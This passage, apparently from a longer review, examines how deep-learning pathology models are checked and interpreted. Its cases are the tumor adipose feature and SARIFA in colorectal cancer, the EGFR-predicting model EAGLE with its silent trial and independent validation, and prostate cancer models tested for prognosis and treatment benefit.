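- **Try other models.** MoPaDi's MSI edits also moved the scores of three classifiers built on other encoders in the intended direction. This makes hidden detail tailored to one model less likely. All three had trained on the same slides as the original classifier, so they could still share its shortcuts.
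- **Look for the same difference in real tissue.** If adding lymphocytes raises the score, real tiles with many lymphocytes should usually score higher than similar tiles with few.

### What causes the prediction and what causes the disease

An edit that passes these checks is a real experiment on the model rather than the disease. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats the classifier as the causal system, with the image as the cause and the prediction as the effect. A causal model of the disease would need assumptions about how mutations, cells and tissue affect one another. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) notes that many medical imaging papers use "counterfactual" for any synthetic change to a visible attribute, without such assumptions. Qin and colleagues say they don't use the word in the formal causal sense.

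Adding lymphocytes to an image can raise a model's MSI score, but adding them to a tumor would not damage its DNA repair. The faulty repair comes first and leads to abnormal proteins, which attract the lymphocytes. If a model has learned to use one hospital's stain as a shortcut, changing the stain will also change the prediction. If an edit has no effect, the feature may still be an important result of the mutation, but one the model never learned to use.

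Žigutytė and colleagues suggest using edited images to choose which ideas to test in the laboratory, which is reasonable when the classifier is accurate. But their MSI classifier had an AUC of only 0.73, and 0.67 on frozen tissue from another collection, so they treat its edits mainly as an audit of the classifier. Researchers would have to introduce a mutation into living cells to learn whether it causes a change in tissue.

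## Teaching pathologists to recognize a feature found by a model

The best-documented case of pathologists learning from a model involves the tumor adipose feature, a pattern of cancer cells close to fat in colorectal tumors. Researchers from Google and the Medical University of Graz in Austria described it in 2021, and two pathologists in Italy later scored it under the microscope in tissue from patients at their own hospital.

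### How a survival model led to the feature

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a model to predict death from colorectal cancer in patients with stage II or III disease, meaning the cancer had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall or spread to nearby lymph nodes, but not to distant organs. They developed the model on 3,652 cases and tested it on 1,239 others from the same years and 738 later ones, all from Graz. The model, trained with the Cox loss, averaged the embeddings of a patient's tiles and calculated a risk score from the average. Its AUC for death within five years was 0.70 in the first test set and 0.69 in the second.

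Common ways of interpreting a model gave the team no clear insight, according to Wulczyn and Liu (2023), in *Learning from deep learning*, Google's account of the project. The researchers therefore asked how well other measurements could reproduce the model's scores. They reported the answer as R²:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the model's score for patient i, ŷᵢ is the score estimated from the other measurements, and ȳ is the average score. R² is 1 if the measurements reproduce every score and 0 if they do no better than guessing the average. With nine clinical and pathological variables, including age, tumor grade and how far the cancer had spread, R² was 0.18 in both test sets, so most of the variation in the scores came from something else.

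To find out what the model was detecting, the researchers took 100,000 tumor tiles from the training patients and turned them into embeddings, using a separate network trained on everyday photographs to tell similar images from dissimilar ones. They sorted the embeddings into 200 clusters with a standard program, then assigned every tumor tile in the test sets to the cluster with the nearest center. For each patient, they calculated the percentage of tiles in each cluster. These percentages gave an R² of 0.73 in the first test set and 0.80 in the second. Using only ten of the clusters gave 0.57 and 0.61.

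With so many variables, some of the fit could be due to chance. In 738 patients, 200 columns of random numbers would give an R² of about 0.27. Wulczyn and colleagues used an adjusted R², which corrects for this.

The high values are less surprising once you consider how the model works. Because it averages over tiles, a patient's score is roughly

score = Σₖ pₖ s̄ₖ

where pₖ is the share of the patient's tiles in cluster k and s̄ₖ is the average score of those tiles. If every tile in a cluster had the same score, the percentages would reproduce the patients' scores exactly. The 20 to 27 percent of the variation that remained must come mostly from differences between tiles that the clustering treated as alike. Those differences could include a subvisual feature, or just variations in staining.

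The tiles in one cluster had an average score of 2.76, while the next-highest cluster averaged 0.97. Tiles in which pathologists had marked cancer cells inside vessels, a known sign of a poor prognosis, averaged 1.03. Pathologists who didn't know the scores described the cluster's tiles as small groups of moderately to poorly differentiated tumor cells, meaning cells that have lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue, among a lot of fat. The researchers named this the tumor adipose feature. The share of such tiles alone predicted death within five years with an AUC of 0.66 in the first test set and 0.68 in the second, not far below the whole model's.

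Pathologists described the tiles in another of the ten clusters as out of focus, with mostly low-grade tumor. The cluster's average score of −0.86 was among the lowest. The low tumor grade could explain this score, but the model may also have learned to associate blur with a good prognosis.

A tumor usually has to grow through the muscle of the bowel wall before it reaches much fat, so the feature might only reflect how deep the tumor has grown, which doctors already record as the T category. When Wulczyn and colleagues looked only at T3 tumors, which have grown through the muscle but not through the outer surface of the bowel, both the model's score and the amount of the feature were still associated with survival. Depth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although some T3 tumors extend much further into the fat than others.

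### Learning the feature from examples

Five of the paper's co-authors then tried to learn the feature. Two were pathologists who specialize in tissue, and three were not. They first studied 50 tiles from the cluster: the 25 closest to its center and 25 chosen at random. Next they practiced on 50 new tiles and saw the correct answers afterward. In the final test, they judged 200 more tiles, half of them from the cluster.

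The two pathologists agreed with the clustering program on 87.0 and 90.5 percent of the tiles, and the other three people on 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 percent. Since guessing would match the program half the time, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.74 to 0.91. The pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5 percent of the tiles, more often than either agreed with the program, so they may have formed a shared idea of the feature that differed slightly from the cluster.

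The test was easier than reading a slide, because half of the tiles had the feature. If only 5 percent of a slide's tiles had it, a reader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 would have a PPV of about 0.32. But a pathologist looking at a whole slide can also use the surrounding tissue, which a single tile doesn't show.

### Scoring 258 patients in another hospital

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists' own scores would predict survival in 258 consecutive patients with stage II or III colon cancer from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in digestive tract diseases, first reviewed and discussed the example tiles from Graz, studied images at several magnifications, and practiced together on older cases from their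 hospital.

Each pathologist then examined all of a patient's tumor slides under an ordinary microscope, without knowing how long the patient had lived, and recorded the feature as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several places) or widespread. They chose the same category for 72 percent of patients. For 90 percent of patients, they agreed on whether the feature was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 0.80). They settled their disagreements by looking at the slides together.

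The study reports survival as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, the death rate in one group is twice that in the other. These are the ratios compared with the 138 patients without the feature, adjusted for cancer stage, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Extent of the feature | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
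| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues call the association quantity-dependent, but the figures don't show risk rising step by step. Only widespread involvement was associated with worse survival. The two smaller groups include too few patients to rule out a moderate effect.

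In their main planned analysis, the researchers counted the feature as present if it was multifocal or widespread. The hazard ratio was 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) for death from any cause and 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) for death from colorectal cancer. The second result is not statistically significant, probably because only 36 patients were known to have died of the disease. A standard formula gives the number of deaths needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a given hazard ratio:

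deaths needed = 7.85 / [p (1 − p) (ln HR)²]

Here p is the share of patients with the feature, which is 94 of 258, or 0.36. The team had planned to detect a hazard ratio of 2.5, which would take about 40 deaths. Detecting a ratio of 1.86 would take about 88 deaths.

The researchers also adjusted for age, sex, grade, tumor type, invasion of vessels, and the tumor's location in the colon. After these adjustments, the hazard ratio for widespread involvement was 1.79 (1.14 to 2.81) for death from any cause and 2.19 (1.01 to 4.75) for death from colorectal cancer. The second figure is fragile because the statistical model had about ten variables and fewer than four deaths per variable. The researchers could not adjust properly for MSI because its status was unknown in 173 patients.

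The study is still good evidence that pathologists can learn a feature from a model and use it to predict survival. It is weaker evidence that pathologists elsewhere would score the feature the same way, because the two readers worked at the same institution and had trained together. The study also compared the pathologists' scores with survival, not with the model's scores for the same patients, so it doesn't show how much of the model's predictive ability they gained.

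### A similar sign that pathologists found without a model

In 2021, the year Wulczyn and colleagues published their model, pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, described a similar sign in colon cancer, which they called SARIFA ("Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas"). A tumor has the sign if, anywhere along its advancing edge, a gland or a group of at least five tumor cells directly touches fat cells, with no inflammation or newly formed fibrous stroma in between.

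Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, reviewed the tiles that Wulczyn and colleagues had published to see how far the tumor adipose feature and SARIFA overlap. Of 175 tiles with the tumor adipose feature, 117 (66.9 percent) also showed SARIFA. None of the 125 tiles without the feature did. In the tiles that showed only the tumor adipose feature, a little stroma or inflammation often separated the tumor from the fat. Sometimes only mucus touched the fat, and in some tiles the program had apparently misclassified inflammation or nerve tissue as tumor.

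The overlap was larger in the examples used for teaching. Direct contact appeared in all 25 tiles closest to the cluster's center and in 9 of the 10 example images in the Monza study, but in 63 of the 100 randomly chosen tiles in the readers' final test. The Monza pathologists may therefore have learned something closer to SARIFA than to the model's cluster.

Reitsam and colleagues reviewed 207 colorectal tumors from The Cancer Genome Atlas to find out whether closeness without contact matters. They found SARIFA in 69 and only the tumor adipose feature in another 45. Patients in the second group did not have significantly worse survival than the 93 with neither feature. The researchers suggest that direct contact accounts for most of the difference in survival. That may be right, but a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and follow-up was short.

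The overlap makes the tumor adipose feature less novel than it first seemed, because pathologists had found a very similar sign by eye. Fat cells are among the easiest things to recognize on a routine slide, so the discovery in both cases was that a familiar sight was worth recording. The overlap also makes the finding more credible, because two groups reached it by different routes, and a quirk of one model or one laboratory's staining would be unlikely to produce that agreement.

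### Larger studies since 2025

The new validation studies have scored SARIFA rather than the tumor adipose feature. The evidence that human scores for the model's feature predict survival still comes mainly from the 258 patients in Monza, with some support from the archive cases that Reitsam and colleagues reviewed.

The evidence for SARIFA is much stronger. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival* (Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,876 Finnish patients in two groups. After adjustment for stage, tumor budding, DNA repair status, BRAF mutation and other factors, the hazard ratio for death from colorectal cancer was 1.75 (1.35 to 2.25) in one group and 2.09 (1.43 to 3.05) in the other. When eight readers scored the same 30 cases, their average kappa was 0.80, although five of them were researchers rather than pathologists.

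*Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (Foersch, Harb and colleagues, 2025), a German study, included only tumors that had grown at least as far as T3. This is a stricter test, because tumors that haven't reached the fat usually can't have the sign and also have a better prognosis. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.73 (1.37 to 2.19), and two pathologists agreed with a kappa of 0.917 on 150 cases. Depth can still matter within this group, since Tapiainen and colleagues found that tumors with SARIFA tended to extend further into the fat.

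Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026) combined the available results in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*. The pooled hazard ratio for death from colorectal cancer was 1.77 (1.55 to 2.01) in seven groups with 5,932 patients. The individual results were similar, but all the studies were retrospective. Some of the people who proposed the sign also carried out the meta-analysis. Reitsam and colleagues want to rename the sign "tumour–adipocyte contact", which is easier to understand.

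The studies had different results when comparing SARIFA with tumor budding, which pathologists already report. In the German patients, high budding had an adjusted hazard ratio of 4.08, compared with 1.73 for SARIFA. In the Finnish patients, according to Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, SARIFA remained significant after full adjustment, but budding did not. Both studies suggest that SARIFA adds information, but not that it should replace budding.

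It's also unclear whether the sign should affect treatment. Reitsam, Offermans and colleagues (2025) examined this in a large Dutch study, *Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer*. Patients with SARIFA lived longer if they received treatment after surgery, such as chemotherapy, while patients without it seemed to benefit less or not at all. But the difference in benefit between the two groups was not statistically significant when tested directly, and doctors had not assigned treatment at random.

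### Why contact with fat might matter

Fat cells may supply a tumor with energy. Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in handling fatty acids, FABP4 and CD36, were more active in tumors with the tumor adipose feature. But they measured RNA from whole pieces of tissue, and both genes are also very active in fat cells. A sample with more fat would therefore give the same result even if the cancer cells had not changed. This is a real possibility, because the genes that were more active when tumor and fat were in direct contact than when they were only close together included ADIPOQ, which is typical of fat cells. Researchers could settle this by measuring the activity of FABP4 and CD36 separately in cancer cells and fat cells on the slide.

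The immune system may also be involved. Tapiainen and colleagues found fewer T cells in tumors with SARIFA, and more macrophages of a type associated with tumor growth. A weak immune response could let the tumor reach the fat, or contact with fat could weaken the response. Slides from a single point in time can't show which came first.

### Steps for teaching other features

The colorectal studies suggest a procedure for other features, including some steps that the researchers did not take:

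1. Isolate the feature and confirm that it affects the model's output, for example by editing only the fat out of an image.
2. Write a definition that covers borderline cases. SARIFA's definition gives a minimum number of cells and requires direct contact, whereas nobody has set a distance for the tumor adipose feature. Random examples are as important as typical ones, because they show what the definition leaves out.
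3. Train pathologists who did not help develop the model, and give them feedback during practice. Then test them on new tiles and on whole slides, where the feature is as rare as it is in real patients.
4. Measure agreement before the readers discuss any of the test cases, and include readers from several hospitals. The kappa should refer to the cutoff that pathologists will actually use.
5. Fix that cutoff, then test the scores on new patients, with enough deaths to detect a realistic effect. Running the model on the same slides would show how much of its predictive ability the readers have acquired.
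6. Check whether the feature adds information to existing signs, such as stage, depth, budding and MSI.
7. Look for a mechanism, first by measuring molecules where the feature occurs and then by experiments on living cells.

Pathologists can use a feature before they know the mechanism behind it. Tumor grade, for example, was useful long before anyone could explain it in molecular terms. But knowing the mechanism makes it easier to predict where a feature will fail, such as in patients who receive a new kind of treatment.

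### Features that people may not be able to learn

The tumor adipose feature was a favorable case for teaching pathologists. The network that grouped the tiles had learned what makes photographs look alike, so it was likely to find patterns that people can see. Wulczyn and colleagues then focused on a cluster with a very high score and a distinctive appearance. A faint change in the texture of nuclei might have been spread over many clusters, none of which would have stood out.

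Some features may be visible but hard to put into words. Readers can still learn these from examples and feedback, as the five readers in the Graz study did. Researchers can then measure how well the readers agree and compare their scores with survival. But two pathologists who disagree about a slide have no written rule to settle the matter, and each new reader needs the same set of examples.

Pathologists may be unable to see other features even after training. On a test like the one in Graz, with 200 tiles, half of which have the feature, a reader who is guessing will usually score between 43 and 57 percent. A reader who scores 62 percent after practice has probably learned something, but far too little to score patients reliably.

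## Checking predictions against molecular tests and patient outcomes

A prediction can be right even if it depends on a feature that no pathologist can learn to see. Researchers can check the prediction against an independent measurement, such as DNA sequencing.

A laboratory can confirm a predicted mutation within weeks, but a survival prediction takes years to check. If a model predicts that a patient will benefit from a drug, that patient's outcome can't confirm the prediction, because nobody can see how the same person would have done without the drug. Researchers have to compare groups of patients instead.

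### A lung cancer model checked by sequencing

Some lung adenocarcinomas, the most common type of lung cancer, have a mutation in the gene EGFR. Patients with this mutation usually do best if they start with a drug that blocks the overactive EGFR protein, so oncologists want to know whether a tumor has it before choosing a treatment. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, sequencing up to 505 genes takes a median of 18 days. The center's rapid test for common EGFR mutations takes about two days but uses up tissue. Lung biopsies are tiny, and up to a quarter of patients end up with too little tissue for sequencing.

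In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed EAGLE to replace some of the rapid tests with a prediction from the routine slide. They fine-tuned Prov-GigaPath on 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Their full dataset had 8,461 slides from four institutions in the United States, Sweden and Germany, and they also tested EAGLE on 519 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

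The researchers used sequencing as the reference. In 1,685 patients who had both laboratory tests, the rapid test had a specificity of 0.993 but a sensitivity of only 0.918, partly because it doesn't look for some less common mutations. If the researchers had used the rapid test instead, they would have counted EAGLE as wrong whenever it detected a mutation that the rapid test missed.

These are the AUCs on slides that the team had not used for training:

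| Source of the slides | Slides | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering | 1,742 | 0.847 |
| Mount Sinai, New York, Philips scanner | 294 | 0.870 |
| Mount Sinai, Aperio scanner | 241 | 0.877 |
| Mount Sinai, Pramana scanner | 259 | 0.884 |
| Sahlgrenska University Hospital, Gothenburg | 95 | 0.772 |
| Technical University of Munich | 76 | 0.808 |
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | 519 | 0.860 |

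The combined AUC for all the outside slides was 0.870, higher than at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which supplied the training slides. But the two sets had different mixes of tumors, so the higher figure doesn't mean that EAGLE works better elsewhere. The Memorial Sloan Kettering slides included metastases, for which the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.90 for primary lung tumors. The archive, the largest outside collection, has only primary tumors. The combined figure also counts most Mount Sinai slides two or three times, once for each scanner.

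The lower AUC in Gothenburg may be due to chance. If 15 of the 95 tumors had a mutation, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.92. That interval is too wide to tell whether EAGLE is less accurate on the hospital's slides.

The scanner made little difference to the AUC at Mount Sinai, but individual scores did change. Among 224 slides scanned on all three machines, the correlation between scores from any two scanners was 0.83 to 0.94. A patient whose score is near a cutoff could therefore get a different result on another machine.

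A technician could detect the causes of some errors before running the model. When the researchers removed archive slides with artifacts severe enough to hide the tissue structure, the AUC rose from 0.860 to 0.918. EAGLE also tended to do better on slides with more tissue. In another 765 patients from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the AUC varied with the site of the metastasis. It was 0.83 for the liver, 0.79 for the brain, 0.74 for lymph nodes and 0.71 for bone. The team proposed EAGLE only for primary tumors.

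### Running the model on new patients in secret

In a silent trial, a model analyzes patients' slides as they arrive, but the treating doctors don't see its output. Campanella and colleagues ran one at Memorial Sloan Kettering from May to August 2024. Every hour, software ran EAGLE on newly scanned slides from lung cancer patients whose tissue had been sent for molecular testing. It processed 315 slides, 197 of them from primary tumors. For those 197, the AUC was 0.890, close to the 0.896 for primary tumors among the 765 earlier patients. The predictions were ready a median of 44 minutes after the molecular laboratory registered the case.

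None of these slides existed when the team finished the model, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit them. The trial also used the first slice of each tissue block, whereas the training slides came from the last slice, cut after the laboratory had taken what it needed for sequencing. But all the patients came from the hospital that had supplied the training slides, so traces of its staining could still have helped the model. The outside results make it unlikely that such traces explain most of EAGLE's accuracy. According to Mount Sinai's *Study Shows How AI Could Help Pathologists Match Cancer Patients*, the team plans to extend the silent trial to more sites.

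### Sending only the middle scores to the rapid test

EAGLE gives each slide a score between 0 and 1. Under the team's rule, a score below a low cutoff counts as negative and a score above a high cutoff counts as positive, both without a rapid test. Patients with scores in between have the rapid test as usual. The researchers chose three pairs of cutoffs on the earlier patients and then applied them to the 197 patients in the silent trial:

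| Setting | Low cutoff | High cutoff | NPV | PPV | Rapid tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 0.004 | 0.999 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 18% |
| Middle | 0.023 | 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 37% |
| Loosest | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.984 | 43% |

For example, a patient with a score of 0.02 would get the rapid test at the strictest setting but count as negative at the loosest. The strictest setting would have avoided about 35 of the 197 tests, and the loosest about 85. For comparison, the rapid test on its own had an NPV of 0.954 and a PPV of 0.988 in the 1,685 patients.

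The NPVs and PPVs in the table describe the whole procedure, including the rapid tests, so they don't measure how often EAGLE's own results were correct. Suppose that 130 patients get a negative result, 60 from EAGLE and 70 from the rapid test, and that 5 of these results are wrong. The NPV of the procedure is 125/130, or 0.96. If two of the errors came from EAGLE, the NPV of EAGLE's results would be 58/60, or 0.97. If all five did, it would be 55/60, or 0.92.

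Campanella and colleagues describe the new procedure as noninferior to the rapid test, but the trial was small. At the loosest setting, the 95 percent confidence interval for the NPV is 0.930 to 0.992, so the true value could be a little lower than the rapid test's. The paper's intervals for PPV are probably a mistake, because they are identical to those for NPV and four of the six don't contain the corresponding PPV.

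All the cutoffs are also very close to 0 or 1, so a slight shift in the scores at another hospital, perhaps from a different scanner, could move many patients across them. The team has published the model so that other laboratories can set their own cutoffs.

### Why patients would still need sequencing

A positive result from EAGLE isn't enough to choose a drug. Different EGFR mutations require different drugs, and EAGLE doesn't tell the mutations apart. Sequencing also covers other genes, some of which have their own targeted drugs. Campanella and colleagues therefore propose EAGLE as a way to save tissue for sequencing, and want sequencing to confirm a mutation before a patient starts a drug that targets it.

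Sequencing every patient would also let a hospital keep checking the model, because the hospital could eventually compare each prediction with a laboratory result. The hospital couldn't do this for patients with too little tissue to sequence, though predictions from the slide might be most useful for them. EAGLE may be less accurate for these patients, since it does worse on small samples.

### What EAGLE's errors suggest

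The cases a model gets wrong can offer clues to what it detects. Some tumors with high EAGLE scores had no EGFR mutation, but sequencing found alterations in genes with a similar role, including ERBB2 insertions, ROS1 fusions, and mutations that cause cells to skip part of MET. Like EGFR, these three genes encode proteins that can make cells grow when overactive. Campanella and colleagues suggest that these tumors look like those with EGFR mutations. If so, EAGLE detects how an overactive growth signal changes the tissue, rather than a change specific to EGFR. The hobnail-shaped cells that Kim and colleagues linked to EGFR mutations might be part of this shared appearance.

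This is a reasonable idea, but a few errors can't prove it. At the loosest setting, a PPV of 0.984 is consistent with a single false positive among about 60 positive results, and even a lower cutoff would add only a limited number of cases. The researchers also decided which alterations were related after seeing the sequencing results. If half of all tumors without an EGFR mutation have an alteration that a reviewer might call related, three false positives would all have one by chance 12.5 percent of the time.

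A list of errors also leaves out the tumors with ERBB2, MET or ROS1 alterations that got low scores. If most tumors with these alterations scored low, the alterations would not explain the high scores. Smoking history is another possible explanation, because EGFR mutations, ERBB2 insertions and ROS1 fusions are all more common in people who have never smoked. EAGLE may have learned what tumors in these people look like. To separate these explanations, researchers could collect many tumors without EGFR mutations and, among patients with similar smoking histories, compare the scores of tumors with and without these alterations.

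The missed mutations are easier to interpret. Too few patients with a mutation scored below the low cutoff, so the researchers looked at those who scored below 0.5. Some samples were loose cells without the tumor's structure, and others were mostly blood. A few tumors looked unusual for EGFR-mutated cancer, with many lymphocytes or with long, spindle-shaped cells. One sample with a score of 0.43 had so little tumor that fewer than 5 percent of its DNA readings showed the mutation, which made it a borderline case for sequencing too. Under the two-cutoff rule, that patient would have had the rapid test. A laboratory can use this information without knowing what EAGLE detects, for example by sending every sample with very little tumor to the rapid test, whatever its score.

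### What an independent test found

Because EAGLE is public, researchers who had no part in developing it could test it. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, did so in 1,759 patients from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 339 from a European study. They also tested DeepGEM, another public model for predicting EGFR mutations. These are the AUCs with 95 percent confidence intervals:

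| Patients | EAGLE | DeepGEM |
|---|---|---|
| The Cancer Genome Atlas | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 0.88 (0.82–0.93) |
| European study | 0.81 (0.74–0.88) | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) |
| Dana-Farber, all patients | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) | 0.68 (0.65–0.70) |
| Dana-Farber, Asian patients | 0.68 (0.55–0.78) | 0.52 (0.39–0.65) |

Rakaee and colleagues first ran both models on the archive slides to check that they had set them up correctly. The two were almost equally accurate there, but DeepGEM did much worse in Boston. Its accuracy on a public archive was therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy in a hospital. The researchers think EAGLE held up better because its developers fine-tuned the encoder, whereas DeepGEM uses a frozen one. That may be part of the reason, but the models were also trained on different patients, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

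EAGLE's AUC at Dana-Farber was 0.83 overall, but 0.68 in Asian patients and 0.66 in 100 samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The published percentages imply that about 95 of the 1,759 patients, or roughly 5 percent, were Asian. EAGLE can perform poorly in a group that small with little effect on the overall AUC. But 60 of the Asian patients, or 63 percent, had an EGFR mutation, compared with 25 percent of all patients, so missed mutations could harm a larger share of them.

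The higher share of mutations in Asian patients doesn't explain their lower AUC. When the researchers drew samples of the two groups with equal shares of mutations, the mean AUC was still 0.67 (interval 0.53 to 0.82) for Asian patients and 0.83 (0.70 to 0.94) for European patients. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

If EAGLE does detect an appearance that several mutations share, that could explain part of the gap. Lung cancer patients in East Asia are more often nonsmokers, and if the same was true of the Asian patients in Boston, more of their EGFR-negative tumors may have had alterations in ERBB2, ROS1 or similar genes. Those tumors would be harder to distinguish from EGFR-mutated tumors. Staining can't easily explain the gap, because the same hospital treated both groups. DeepGEM was no better than chance in these patients, although its developers had trained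 it on Chinese patients.

Rakaee and colleagues also tried the two-cutoff rule, with new cutoffs of 0.03 and 0.95. It saved 57 percent of the rapid tests, with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.99. At that sensitivity, the rule would miss about 69 of the 432 mutated tumors at Dana-Farber, while a rapid test as sensitive as the one at Memorial Sloan Kettering would miss about 35. The researchers note that stricter cutoffs would miss fewer tumors but save fewer tests. They appear to have chosen and tested the cutoffs on the same patients, which tends to make results look better than they will be for new patients.

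With that sensitivity and specificity, the NPV is 0.95 when 25 percent of patients have a mutation, but only 0.78 when 63 percent do, as in the Asian patients. More than one in five negative results would then be wrong. The true NPV for the Asian patients could be even lower, because EAGLE is also worse at distinguishing mutated from unmutated tumors in this group.

### When the answer takes years

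No laboratory test can confirm that a man's prostate cancer will spread within ten years, so researchers have to run the model on slides from patients treated long ago and compare its predictions with what happened to those patients. Treatment may have changed since then. If it has, the model may still rank patients correctly by risk, but the percentages it reports may be too high or too low.

ArteraAI Prostate, made by Artera, uses a scanned biopsy slide to estimate a patient's 10-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorized it for this use on July 31, 2025. Artera had trained it on patient groups with 1,133 metastases and 931 deaths from the disease. In a separate study of 886 patients, 28.1 percent of the high-risk category had a metastasis within ten years, compared with 3.3 percent of the low-risk category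 and 8.1 percent overall.

Here too, the averages combine groups with different risks. In the low-risk category, the 10-year risk was 9.0 percent among African American patients and 2.9 percent among other patients. African American patients with a "low" result therefore had a slightly higher risk than the average for the whole study. The FDA points out that only 72 of the patients were African American. If 30 of them were in the low-risk category, 9 percent would be about three men, so the estimate could easily change with more data.

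### Why a good prognosis model may not help choose a treatment

A model that predicts metastasis does not necessarily predict who will benefit from a drug. Suppose hormone therapy lowers every man's risk of metastasis by 40 percent. A man's risk would fall from 20 percent to 12 percent, or from 5 percent to 3 percent. Knowing the risk is useful because the first man's risk falls by 8 percentage points and the second's by only 2. But the therapy reduces both risks by the same proportion, and the model has not detected anything that makes a tumor sensitive to the therapy.

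To show that a model detects such a difference, researchers test for an interaction between the treatment and the model's result. With hazard ratios, the calculation is

ln(hazard) = baseline + aT + bM + cTM

T is 1 for men who received the therapy and 0 for the others, and M is 1 for men with a positive result from the model and 0 for the others. The hazard ratio for the therapy is e^a in men with a negative result and e^(a+c) in men with a positive result. If c is zero, the therapy has the same relative effect in both groups, even if the model predicts metastasis very well.

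Finding a statistically significant benefit in one group and no significant benefit in the other doesn't establish that the treatment effect differs between them. Suppose the true hazard ratio is 0.64 in both groups. A study would detect the benefit nearly 90 percent of the time in a group with 200 metastases, but only about a third of the time in a group with 50, so the smaller group would often seem not to benefit. *Stroma, Stress and Mitotic Control in Prostate Cancer* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that researchers should specify the interaction test, which compares the effects directly, in advance.

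The patients should also come from a trial that assigned treatment at random. In ordinary practice, doctors tend to give hormone therapy to men with worse tumors, so treated men may do worse even if the therapy helps them. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded differences, such as grade and age, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient was too frail for the therapy.

A study can use data from a randomized trial without testing whether an algorithm predicts who will benefit from a treatment. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* (2026) describes a test of two earlier Artera algorithms in 318 men from a randomized trial. The researchers combined the two treatment groups because the treatments had given similar results. Higher scores were associated with more metastases and more deaths from prostate cancer, which supports using the scores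 for prognosis but doesn't show whom either treatment helped.

### Testing a hormone therapy prediction in a randomized trial

Radiation can cure prostate cancer that has not spread, and adding hormone therapy lowers the risk that it will spread later. But in most men who receive radiation alone, the cancer never spreads, and hormone therapy can cause hot flashes, loss of libido, weaker muscles and thinner bones. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) developed a model to identify the men who would benefit from hormone therapy.

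The researchers trained the model's prediction stage on data from 2,024 men in two trials. All the men in one trial received hormone therapy with their radiation, and none in the other did. A difference between the trials, such as how hospitals prepared the slides, could therefore look like an effect of the therapy. This made it especially important to test the finished model in a trial that assigned the therapy at random.

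That trial was RTOG 9408, which compared radiation alone with radiation plus four months of hormone therapy. Slides were available for 1,594 men, with a median follow-up of 14.9 years. The model classified 543 of them as likely to benefit:

| | Model positive | Model negative |
|---|---|---|
| Metastasis within 15 years, radiation alone | 14.4% | 7.4% |
| Metastasis within 15 years, with hormone therapy | 4.0% | 6.9% |
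| Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | 10.5 (5.4 to 15.5) | 0.5 (−2.8 to 3.7) |
| Hazard ratio for hormone therapy (95% interval) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.63) | 0.92 (0.59 to 1.43) |

If these estimates are right, doctors would have to treat about 10 men with a positive result to prevent one metastasis, compared with about 200 men with a negative result. The ratio of the two hazard ratios, e^c in the formula, is 0.34/0.92, or 0.37. Its 95 percent interval, estimated from the published intervals, runs from about 0.18 to 0.78. In the paper's preprint, Spratt and colleagues report a P value of 0.01 for the interaction.

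The model also seems to measure more than how aggressive a tumor is, because men with positive and negative results were similar in tumor stage, standard risk group and level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors use to assess the disease. Nobody has shown what the model detects in the images, but the trial provides evidence that it detects something related to the therapy.

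The evidence that the therapy did not benefit men with a negative result is weaker. Spratt and colleagues conclude that most men at intermediate risk did not benefit, but the confidence interval for men with a negative result includes a reduction of up to 3.7 percentage points. In these men, the hazard ratio for death from prostate cancer was 0.74, with an interval of 0.45 to 1.22, so the therapy may have prevented some deaths.

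The interaction was also not significant for overall survival (P = 0.23) or for survival without metastasis (P = 0.31). Spratt and colleagues point out that 78 percent of the deaths had causes other than the cancer, which would hide an effect on the cancer. That is a fair explanation, but the trial still does not show that men live longer if doctors follow the model.

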